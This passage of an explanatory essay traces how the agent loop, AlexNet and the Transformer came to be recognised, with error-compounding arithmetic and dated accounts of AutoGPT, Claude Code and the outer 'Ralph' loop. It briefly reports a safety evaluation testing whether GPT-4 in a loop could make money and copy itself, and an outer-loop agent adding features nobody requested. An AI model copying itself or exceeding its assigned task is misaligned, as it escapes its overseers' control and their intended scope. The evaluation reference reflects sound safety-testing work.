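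Developers can use the loop itself to train a model more directly for agentic work. In one method, people carry out tasks with the same tools as the agent, and the model learns to imitate them. In another, the model attempts many tasks, a program checks the outcomes, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Plaat and colleagues point out that agents can thus produce new training data at a time when existing datasets are getting harder to improve. People or programs have to check and filter that data.

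WebGPT is an early example of learning from demonstrations. Every version had the browser, so the results show how much such training can add when the tools stay the same. Training on eight times as many demonstrations improved the system more than enlarging the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain at about 13, although this training used only about 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

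A company that owns both the model and the scaffold can train the model in the scaffold its customers will use. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this may be why Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard inside Claude Code, though they can't confirm it from their data. If so, the advantage doesn't seem to extend to every task. Opus 4.5 did just as well on METR's tasks in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code, so most of what it had learned about long software tasks apparently carried over. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence of this, because METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI also offered and which may work better in Codex.

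### Why a slightly better model can make the loop work

The way errors accumulate over a long task also helps to explain how the same loop can fail with one model and succeed with the next. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, then

P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this to 0.5 gives the number of steps that the agent can complete half the time, which is a rough counterpart to METR's time horizon:

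n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step, p | Steps at 50% success, n₅₀ | Chance of finishing a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 13 | 8% |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 61% |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 95% |

When errors are rare, n₅₀ is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Improving from 95% to 99% is a gain of four points on a single step, but in a 50-step task it turns an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. METR's basic loop may have benefited in this way. If its tasks had all taken ten steps, an increase in p from 0.74 to 0.89 would have been enough to raise the success rate from 5% to 30%.

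But real errors are not independent. SWE-agent rejects an edit that introduces a serious error, such as an extra bracket. GPT-4 Turbo eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but after a failed attempt its chance of ever succeeding fell to 57.2%. If both figures describe the same edits, the success rate s of first attempts satisfies 0.905 = s + (1 − s) × 0.572, so s is about 78%. After one failure, the agent was therefore less likely to succeed in all its remaining attempts combined than it had been on its first.

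Tasks also differ in difficulty. Luu notes that on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where each model attempts every task four times, the best models solve most tasks either every time or hardly ever. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 90% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is 95% per step, for which the formula predicts success on 0.6% of 100-step tasks, but it would complete half of them.

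The assumption that one error ruins the task matters even more, because a loop gives the agent a chance to correct its mistakes. Let r be the fraction of errors that the agent notices and repairs. The probability that a step leaves no lasting error is then

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, p′ is 0.99. The agent can manage about 69 steps instead of 13, although it still makes mistakes at the same rate. The calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take and any new errors they introduce.

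To help the model recover from errors, SWE-agent rejects faulty edits and shows the model what went wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the success rate fell from 18% to 15%. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they corrected an error partway through a run, but this is a correlation, and an easier task or a better model could explain both the correction and the success. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace's two structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often than ReAct did.

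A high value of r requires both a loop and a capable model. In a single call, r is zero for any mistake that shows up only when the code runs. A weak model in a loop receives the error message but may not be able to use it.

### Multiplier or plumbing

This evidence could mean that the loop amplified what models could do, adding little until they became reliable enough and a great deal afterwards. Alternatively, the loop may be something every agent needs but that explains little of what agents can now do.

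Timing is a good argument for the plumbing view. METR tested Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop that works much like the one Yao and colleagues described in 2022. In the years between, agents went from buying items in a simulated shop to completing hours of software work. A loop that stayed almost the same can't account for that change by itself, and Huntley's remark that the model does the heavy lifting seems right about this change. Gary Marcus's emphasis on the surrounding software fits the results on costs and web tasks better than it fits METR's results on long software tasks.

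Luu offers some practical support for Marcus. Having independent agents repeatedly check each suspected bug greatly reduced false alarms, and Luu steadily found real bugs with a model probably weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. An acquaintance had spent a day sorting through unreliable bug reports from Mythos. Luu concludes that a reasonable set-up matters at least as much as having the latest model. This is one programmer's experience with a task that consists mostly of checking.

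There may be no numerical way to divide the credit between the loop and the model. GPT-4 Turbo solved 85% fewer problems when a single call replaced SWE-agent. METR's basic loop completed 83% fewer tasks when the raw model replaced the post-trained GPT-4. These figures come from different experiments, but they show why the shares can add up to well over 100%: when success requires both parts, removing either one eliminates most of it.

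If the loop multiplies a model's ability, it should help better models more. The evidence for this is mixed. ReAct prompting worked poorly on HotpotQA with the smaller PaLM models, as one would expect. But Claude 3 Opus, which did better than GPT-4 Turbo in a single call, gained less from SWE-agent. The comparison is hard to make for current models, since no model can use a single call to attempt the tasks that matter most.

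Training inside the loop complicates the plumbing view. A model trained with tools keeps what it learned in its parameters, so all of that learning is counted as the model's contribution in experiments that change only the scaffold around a finished model. Some of it would not exist without a loop to train in. The loop's total effect is therefore probably larger than these experiments suggest, even if a plain loop works about as well as an elaborate one. Developers were also changing the models to suit the loop, rather than simply waiting for better ones.

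## When the agent loop was recognised, 2023 to 2026

People wrote a great deal while agents were being developed, so their dated statements can show whether anyone saw the importance of the agent loop before agents became useful. Programmers use the word "loop" for two things. The loop described so far, the inner loop, runs inside an agent and repeats after each tool call. An outer loop is a separate program that starts an agent, waits for it to finish, and then restarts it or gives it another job. The inner loop attracted wide attention in the spring of 2023, but the outer loop did not until the end of 2025.

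### The excitement of spring 2023

Matt Webb tried the ReAct method in March 2023, using LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to other programs. It worked so well that Webb spent half a day searching the source code for a complicated part and couldn't find one. The best candidate was a prompt of a few dozen lines that demonstrated the cycle of thoughts, actions and observations. One of Webb's examples was Geoffrey Litt's program, which answered basketball questions using a statistics website. The model queried the site for the best player, and the site returned a message that "best" was too vague. The model then queried it for the highest scorer, which worked.

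Webb was sure this mattered, because it gave AI the ability to reason, use tools and pursue a goal. Webb also described a safety test in which evaluators had put GPT-4 in a simple loop to see whether it could make money and set up copies of itself. GPT-4 failed, but Webb guessed that success would take only more tools and a slightly better model, perhaps GPT-5. Others quickly tried the method. On 17 March, Willison (2023) published a minimal version that anyone could run, *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*.

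Two weeks later the idea reached a much larger audience. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a software company in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on 30 March, and the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on 2 April. Both programs gave GPT-4 a broad goal, such as starting a company, asked it for a list of tasks, then called it repeatedly to work through them. After each task, BabyAGI used further calls to add new tasks and put the list in order. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original version didn't act on GPT-4's answers, so it got no feedback from outside the model. Other developers soon added such feedback.

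VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race* reported that by the middle of April, AutoGPT had 82,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than PyTorch, a leading library for training neural networks. A star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone found the program useful. Still, some of the interest came from experts. In a post of 2 April reprinted by Everyday AI (2023), Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI compared one call to GPT with one instruction on a computer, and suggested stringing calls together into programs with a "cognitive loop".

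Enthusiasm and doubt often came from the same people. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, published that April, called autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of the new AI. It also said that neither project involved deep innovation in machine learning, and that agents would probably need better models to be reliable because GPT-4 was so weak at planning. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital noted in *Agents on the Brain* that AutoGPT had passed 100,000 stars by 21 April, but was unsure how useful such programs were for real tasks.

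Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished nothing so far, though some people liked it for market research. AutoGPT strayed from its task, left work half finished and repeated itself. Mowshowitz still expected several large jumps in capability as people improved the parts, and thought it safer to start with weak models, because if everyone waited, somebody might eventually put a much stronger model in a loop and highly capable agents would appear all at once. Mowshowitz called this an agent overhang.

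A reader commenting on *On AutoGPT* thought AutoGPT would probably amount to "full-on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) once it became cheaper and better at discarding useless actions.

### Disappointment and dispute

Most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes finished a few, but it had trouble staying on course. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task and never moved on to the second.

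Understanding AI compares this with an experiment from around 2009, in which the graduate student Stephane Ross trained a neural network to imitate his driving in a racing game. Ross drove well, so his recordings rarely showed a car near the edge of the track. Whenever the network drifted towards the edge, it was in a situation it had hardly seen, so it made another mistake and soon left the track. Each error in such a system makes the next more likely. Ross got much better results by letting the network drive and showing it how to recover from its mistakes. Language models got comparable practice on a large scale only in 2024, when AI companies put a growing share of their training budgets into post-training, much of which used trial and error.

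That explanation comes from 2025. A year earlier, people still disagreed about whether scaffolds would ever produce capable agents. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from June 2024, called the results so far "underwhelming" and suggested that language models might be unable to plan or handle unfamiliar problems. For example, models did badly on puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, and when researchers disguised the puzzles by changing the words, even the largest models solved almost none.

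The post also gave a rival explanation, from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the models made too many small mistakes to finish a long task. If that was the whole problem, the next generation of models would do much better in the same loop, whereas more looping wouldn't help much if models couldn't plan.

The post's writer gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles, a set of visual problems that smart people find reasonably easy. The writer also gave a 65% chance that language models with scaffolds and tools would improve enough to do original AI research. One reader replied that developers had tried only the simplest and most obvious scaffolds, and that psychology suggested many better ones. The reader wouldn't describe them, for fear of encouraging people to build them.

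Four months later the writer added a note to the top of the post. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had done much better on the block puzzles, including the disguised ones. This result persuaded the writer that language models were considerably more likely to be able to reason in general, which more than a year of work on scaffolds had not done.

The software company StackBlitz had a similar experience. Early in 2024 it tried to build a tool that would write a whole application from a single request, but gave up because the models' code wasn't accurate enough. In the middle of the year its developers tested a new generation of models and decided that the product was now possible. It became Bolt.new. StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, told this story in a podcast that December, and Understanding AI repeats it. Simons had a product to promote, but he had little obvious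 reason to credit other companies' models.

Even people who knew the loop well could miss the change. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, published in December 2024, Willison (2024) wrote that agents still seemed to be perpetually "coming soon". Willison objected that models treat whatever they read as true, so an agent couldn't be trusted to make decisions for anyone. Google's search engine had just described a nonexistent film, *Encanto 2*, apparently after summarising a page of fan fiction. At the start of 2025, Willison predicted that agents would not happen.

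### Claude Code

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a command-line coding agent created by Boris Cherny. The launch attracted little notice because Anthropic announced it only as the second item in a post about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The placement suggests that Anthropic did not expect a hit, although companies also launch early versions quietly for other reasons.

In *2025: The year in LLMs*, Willison (2025) called the release of Claude Code the most impactful event of the year. By then, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Adam Wolff says in *Engineering at AI Speed* that the Claude Code team uses its own agents to produce 90% of its finished code.

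Willison now judged the prediction about agents to have been half right. The assistant that could do anything a user asked had not appeared, but agents that wrote, ran and corrected code were already extremely useful. He gave much of the credit to reasoning models, because they could plan a series of tool calls and revise the plan as results came in. By September he had settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Readers could have drawn much the same definition from Webb's post in March 2023.

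### Ralph and the outer loop

The best-known outer loop is the work of Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. It takes one line on the command line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | coding-agent ; done
```

The line gives a coding agent a file of written instructions, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats this indefinitely. Each run begins with an empty history. Only the project's files carry over, so the agent has to work out from them what remains to be done. Dex (2026) argues in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the point of the method is more to divide a large job into small pieces, each with a fresh history, than to run forever. Long histories tend to make a model's work worse, a problem that programmers call context rot.

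Huntley demonstrated Ralph to about 15 programmers in June 2025 and published it in July. Cursed, a programming language that Ralph had built first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig, followed in September. Dex's results were mixed. In one test, Ralph wrote the specifications for a productivity app and built the app from them, but the specifications were wrong and the app was poor. In another, Dex spent half an hour drafting coding standards with Claude and half an hour refining them with an engineer. Ralph then reorganised a messy project to meet those standards in six hours. The team liked the result but never adopted it, because other people had changed the same code in the meantime. If Ralph ran for too long, it could also add things nobody had asked for, such as quantum-resistant cryptography.

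Ralph went viral in the last weeks of 2025, when Anthropic released an official version. Dex was disappointed with it, as was Wojcik in *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026). Anthropic's version keeps the agent from stopping and gives it the same prompt again, which loses the benefit of a fresh start. Wojcik had published a ready-made set of files for running Ralph, but by January rarely let it run on its own.

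Ralph became a craze six months after Huntley demonstrated it. The method was still one line of code, so the delay must have had other causes. Anthropic's version and many YouTube videos publicised Ralph, and the agents inside the loop had improved a good deal by then.

### The turn of 2026

Programmers' opinion of coding agents changed quickly around the start of 2026. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were only an incremental improvement, but one that "tips across an invisible capability line" and opens up much harder problems. In a talk that May, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) dated the change to November 2025, when coding agents went from often working to mostly working. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training models to write better code, especially inside their own coding agents.

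Recognition came slightly later. Willison said the improvement took a while to become clear, and many programmers first had time to experiment over the holidays. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) recalls writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realising it was the last. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, wrote an account, recommended by Willison, of starting with small programs for collecting YouTube data and moving on to increasingly ambitious projects. There was also some overexcitement. Willison spent part of the holiday having agents write a slow and buggy version of JavaScript in Python that nobody needed.

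Opinion can change suddenly even when models improve gradually. The time horizons METR measured had been growing throughout the year, from under 30 minutes for the best models of 2024 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. But a programmer deciding whether to hand over a day's work mostly wants to know whether checking and repairing the result will take longer than doing the job. A small improvement in reliability can change that answer for many people at about the same time.

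### Loop engineering

In June 2026 the outer loop gained a new name, loop engineering, and some prominent advocates. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer and the creator of the popular AI assistant OpenClaw, gave programmers what he called a monthly reminder to stop prompting coding agents and design loops that prompt the agents instead (The Indian Express, 2026). Cherny had similarly said, "My job is to write loops." Also on 7 June, Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) defined the practice as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent.

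Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, describes a system that finds work on a schedule, hands it to agents and checks the results. The agents work in separate copies of the project so that they don't interfere with one another, and they have access to written project knowledge and outside tools. One agent does the work and another reviews it. The system records progress in a file, because the model retains nothing between runs. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now include all of these parts. In Claude Code, one command repeats a prompt at fixed intervals. Another keeps the agent working until a separate small model determines that it has met a condition, such as passing all the tests.

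This was arguably a smaller conceptual step than the inner loop. Computers have run scheduled jobs for decades, and the podcaster Claire Vo pointed out that anyone who had given an AI assistant a scheduled task had already written a loop (Jacobs, 2026, *Meet "loop engineering"*). The programmer Armin Ronacher made a similar point on 23 June in *The Coming Loop* (2026). He distinguished the loop inside an agent from the one outside it and said that neither was new, because programmers had long been familiar with the first and had built versions of the second, such as Ralph, since the early days of Claude Code.

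Ronacher had a more serious objection to the code. Models tend to respond to an error by adding a local safeguard, when a better programmer would redesign the system so that the error couldn't occur. An outer loop repeats this many times, and the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. Ronacher thought agents working unattended in mid-2026 produced worse code than people and agents had produced together the previous autumn. This is one experienced programmer's opinion, without measurements. Ronacher had, however, successfully used loops to translate a program into another language, and thought they also worked very well for speeding up code, looking for security flaws and doing research. In these cases the agent either transforms existing code or produces something that doesn't have to last.

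Cost is another limit. Osmani, who was otherwise hopeful, told readers to watch their spending, since each agent makes its own calls to a model. When someone asked Steinberger how to make a loop cheaper, he described himself as "the man with unlimited tokens" and suggested running it once an hour or once a day.

### Three readings of the record

People largely recognised the idea of the loop at once. Within six months of ReAct, Webb and Karpathy had explained how the loop worked and why it might matter, and tens of thousands of programmers had at least bookmarked AutoGPT. Webb and Latent Space also said that better models would probably be necessary. These statements refute the claim that people recognised the loop only in hindsight. People couldn't yet recognise a large practical effect, because AutoGPT and BabyAGI hadn't had one.

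Another reading, that people first overrated the loop and then underrated it, is only partly right. The reader who expected AGI from a cheaper AutoGPT overrated it, and Willison underrated it in his forecast for 2025. But much of the criticism in between was accurate. Agents built on GPT-4 were underwhelming, and the forum writer who said so still thought it more likely than not that such systems would eventually do original research. Opinion also swung partly because different people were speaking, since Sequoia Capital and Mowshowitz had expressed doubts at the height of the excitement.

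The third reading, that the loop got credit only after models improved, fits the practical effect best. Simons, the forum writer and Willison all changed their minds after seeing newer models, and none gave a better loop as the reason. Most of the credit went to the models, too. Willison's note of January 2026 is particularly good evidence because it appeared within weeks of the new models. Fowler's recollection and Understanding AI's history came later, so hindsight may have influenced them.

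The outer loop has followed a similar course so far. It had a small group of enthusiasts in mid-2025 and gained wide attention once the agents improved. It is too early to tell whether its advocates in June 2026 overrated it.

Many of the people who called agents a breakthrough had something to gain. Nakajima invested in start-ups, while Cherny and Steinberger worked for companies that sell access to models and earn more when customers run more agents. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. In 2023, Sequoia Capital questioned whether autonomous agents were useful, even though it had invested in LangChain. Wojcik gave up on the autonomous part of a tool he had built and published.

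## AlexNet: old components and quick recognition

After the excitement over AutoGPT, programmers took nearly three years to trust coding agents with much of their work. Computer vision researchers changed their methods faster. In October 2012 a neural network later called AlexNet won an image recognition contest. It contained few new ideas, but a year later most entrants were using the same kind of network.

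### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have labelled by what they show. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest using part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every team trained a program on the same images, then submitted five guesses for each image in a separate test set. The main score, the top-5 error rate, was the percentage of test images for which all five guesses were wrong.

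AlexNet was the work of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its error rate in the 2012 competition as 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two teams had 27.0% and 27.1%. The 2011 winner had 25.8%, so without AlexNet the best result would have been slightly worse than the year before. A figure of 15.3% is also quoted for AlexNet, but that version was trained with extra images. ImageNet's own analysis found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all the categories, so its lead didn't depend on a few easy ones.

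Most of the other teams used similar methods, according to the descriptions published by ImageNet (2012). Their programs first calculated features that people had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of the image, and combined them into one long list of numbers per image. A fairly simple classifier then learned to sort the lists into categories. The Oxford team called its version a conventional pipeline, and the Amsterdam team extended the method of the previous year's winner. The runner-up entered four ways of combining the same kinds of features, with error rates between 26.2% and 27.0%. AlexNet used no hand-designed features and learned every stage from the pixels.

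### What was in the network

Nearly all of AlexNet's main components were older than the contest entry.

| Component | Date | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1980; trained with backpropagation by 1989 | Applies the same small filters all over the image, so it has far fewer parameters to learn |
| Backpropagation | Popularised in 1986 | Calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error |
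| Graphics processors for training | 2009 | Make training many times faster |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Supplies enough labelled examples for a large network |
| Rectified units | 2010 | Speed up learning |
| Dropout | 2012 | Switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, which discourages memorising |

A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total. Older networks often used tanh, which flattens out when the total is large, so changing the parameters has little effect and learning slows. A rectified unit uses f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps rising. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that a small test network learned six times faster with rectified units than with tanh (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue).

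In their history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) call AlexNet "not theoretically novel". They see it as nearly the same design as a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, enlarged from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million. They consider training it on graphics cards the key innovation, though others had already trained deep networks this way.

Enlarging the network still took a lot of engineering. It didn't fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky divided it between two, which exchanged information only at certain layers. Each training run took five or six days. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*.

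The team measured some of its refinements separately. Using two graphics cards, which allowed a larger network, reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Balancing the activity of neighbouring filters reduced it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised nearby results by 0.3. Together these come to 2.7 points, but the lead over the runner-up was almost ten. The comparison is rough, because the tests used the 2010 images and the effects may not simply add up. Still, most of the lead probably came from training a large network on a large dataset, which rectified units, dropout and graphics cards had made practical.

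Better techniques mattered as well as scale. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and added later techniques, including rectified units and dropout. Its error fell by more than half with no extra data or computation (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*).

AlexNet was mostly an incremental step on a much larger scale for people who already worked on neural networks. It was closer to a radical innovation, in Henderson and Clark's sense, for the teams it beat, because it replaced both their hand-designed features and the sequence of stages that connected them, and much of what they knew about designing features lost its value.

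### Why opinion changed within two years

Convolutional networks were popular in the 1990s and then went out of fashion. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from researchers whose approach had since succeeded, but *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of neural networks in vision, also describes the field as fairly sceptical before AlexNet.

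A contest avoids that kind of objection because it ranks entries only by their errors. Koch and Peterson contrast this with peer review and citation, in which many people weigh novelty, usefulness, explanation and other qualities over months or years. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same number at once. It gives a method no credit for other merits, but in this case it forced the field to take seriously an approach that many had dismissed on principle. The gap was also too large to be explained by chance, since Russakovsky and colleagues' 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

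Participants at the contest's workshop in October 2012 nevertheless "vigorously debated" the significance of the result, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). The main question was whether the advantage would carry over to PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark on which a program has to find and outline every object of certain kinds. The doubt was reasonable because most ImageNet photographs have one object near the centre, and PASCAL VOC had only about 20,000 images, too few to train a network of AlexNet's size.

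LeCun (2013), who was hardly neutral, told a conference workshop in June 2013 that deep learning was the hottest topic in computer vision, but that there was some resistance because designing features was the "bread-and-butter" of many researchers. The 2013 contest supports his first remark, since the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, but it also gave doubters some evidence. That year's new task was to detect every object in an image. The winner, a system from Amsterdam, relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a network only to adjust its scores. It scored 22.6% in mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, while a network-based entry from Toronto scored 11.5%.

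Girshick and colleagues settled the question about PASCAL VOC that November, 13 months after it was raised. Their program, R-CNN, picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and runs a convolutional network on each one. Because PASCAL VOC had too few images, they trained the network on ImageNet first and then continued on the smaller dataset. R-CNN scored 53.7%, compared with 35.1% for an earlier system that used the same method of picking regions but hand-designed features.

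R-CNN used Caffe, a free software library with its own version of AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues had also published their code for graphics cards, and a New York University team had released a trained network called OverFeat. These releases mattered because many groups had neither the programming skill nor the labelled images to train such a network. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) describe a typical coffee-room discussion in which one person cites the recent successes and another doubts them. The team tested these doubts by using OverFeat unchanged and adding only a simple classifier for each new task.

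This approach worked well. On a test of recognising indoor scenes, it got 69.0% right, against 64.0% for a specialised system whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. On 102 kinds of flower, it got 86.8%, against 80.7% for the best earlier method, which also used the outline of each flower. It did less well at finding other photographs of the same sculpture. By the 2014 contest, almost all of the 36 teams were using convolutional networks.

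AutoGPT's code was public too, and many people who tried it found it didn't work well. Public code let people judge both AlexNet and AutoGPT quickly, but it helped AlexNet's reputation only because the method worked when others used it.

### A jump of only three years

By AI Impacts' standard, however, AlexNet was not a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares it with the winners of the two earlier contests. The error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, a rate of 2.4 points a year, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points:

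9.4 / 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years of progress

3.9 − 1 year elapsed ≈ 3 years

Error rates seldom fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gave four years, and with its reciprocal, which gave six. Both results, like the original one, are below the ten-year threshold.

There were only two earlier contests, so the trend is based on a single interval, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". The result is also sensitive to small changes in a score. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.3% instead of 25.8%, the earlier rate would have been 0.9 points a year and the same calculation would give a jump of 11 years.

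An error of that size is quite possible. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, and changed more before 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. But the Xerox team, which won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, scored 27.1% in 2012 despite reporting an improved training method. This suggests the later contest was somewhat harder.

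AlexNet looks different in light of the years that followed. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the previous year, as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
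| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 47% |

Measured this way, 2012 looks more like the first year of faster improvement than a single jump. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, so the contest's results went from poor to better than human in the three years after AlexNet. Some of the acceleration came from greater effort, since more teams entered in 2013 than in the previous three years combined. Nobody could have seen the new trend in October 2012, when AlexNet's result was the only one in it.

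A search for trend breaks can therefore miss a breakthrough when the benchmark is new or when the breakthrough mainly affects the rate of later progress. If there was hardly any earlier trend, failing to find a robust discontinuity is weak evidence that none occurred. The vision researchers had a better signal that didn't depend on earlier results. On the same test in the same month, one method scored ten points higher than several good teams, whose scores were all within a point of one another.

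### How much of the later progress came from new algorithms

AlexNet's successors used more computation and used it more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu used data from 124 models tested on ImageNet to estimate how much each change contributed. They fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from a model's training compute, the number of training images and the year. They attribute to "algorithms" any improvement over the years that compute and the number of images don't explain, so their method can't isolate the effect of particular ideas.

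The contributions of algorithms, compute and data interact, so the share each one gets depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged over every possible order, a method known as Shapley values. They estimate that algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner, and compute for 35%. ViT-e is a much larger and later model based on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, they estimate shares of 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

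Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a saving of about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly saving of between eightfold and 1.4-fold. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a halving time of 16 months for reaching AlexNet's own accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that such a low target makes algorithmic progress look slower, because early models can reach it with a little more compute.

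These estimates start from AlexNet, so they leave out its own contribution. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant pace of improvement, because they had too few models from the early years to tell a few large advances from many small ones. Even so, if algorithms account for roughly half of the later gains, AlexNet's successors did much more than enlarge it. AlexNet mattered partly because it gave researchers a design they could keep improving for years.

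## The Transformer: an idea whose effect grew with scale

Language models have kept the same basic design since 2017, when a group at Google published the Transformer. Yet the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality has apparently kept falling several-fold a year. Researchers may have kept finding small improvements to the design, or the benefit of the Transformer itself may have grown each year because developers were using it to train ever larger models.

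### Attention without recurrence

Before 2017, most translation systems and language models used recurrent networks, often long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates with each token. The computer has to finish the 99th token before it can start on the 100th, so it can do little of the work in parallel. The network can also use information from early in the text only if every update since then has preserved it.

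Attention gives the network direct access to the other tokens. In a Transformer, each token gets three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of each query and key list, and the weights for each token i add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. During training, the computer can calculate the outputs for all tokens at once.

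Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks by 2015, two years before the Transformer. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes most of the work that followed as modifying attention or applying it to other tasks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues acknowledge in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) that the best translation systems already used attention to connect the part that read the original sentence with the part that wrote the translation. The Transformer used attention in place of recurrence. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than 2 points above the previous best, after much less training.

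A reviewer who read the Transformer paper in 2017 for NIPS, the conference that accepted it, called it a "quite strikingly different approach" and saw that removing the serial bottleneck would make training much more efficient. In hindsight the step can look more obvious, and *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on translation software, calls it "a natural line of investigation" once attention existed. The review is better evidence of how new the idea seemed, because nobody yet knew what it would lead to. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the Transformer was mainly an architectural innovation, since it rearranged the network around attention, which was already familiar, though it also discarded recurrence, which had been central.

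People at Google at first saw the Transformer as just another interesting AI project, according to Best of AI's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here's the Inside Story*, a summary of a later magazine history. Specialists noticed the idea soon after the conference, but they had no way to measure how useful it would be in a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. OpenAI was the first to exploit it fully, in its GPT models.

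### A smooth 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate of progress in this period gives the Transformer a fairly modest role. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure was the pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. They fitted an equation of this form:

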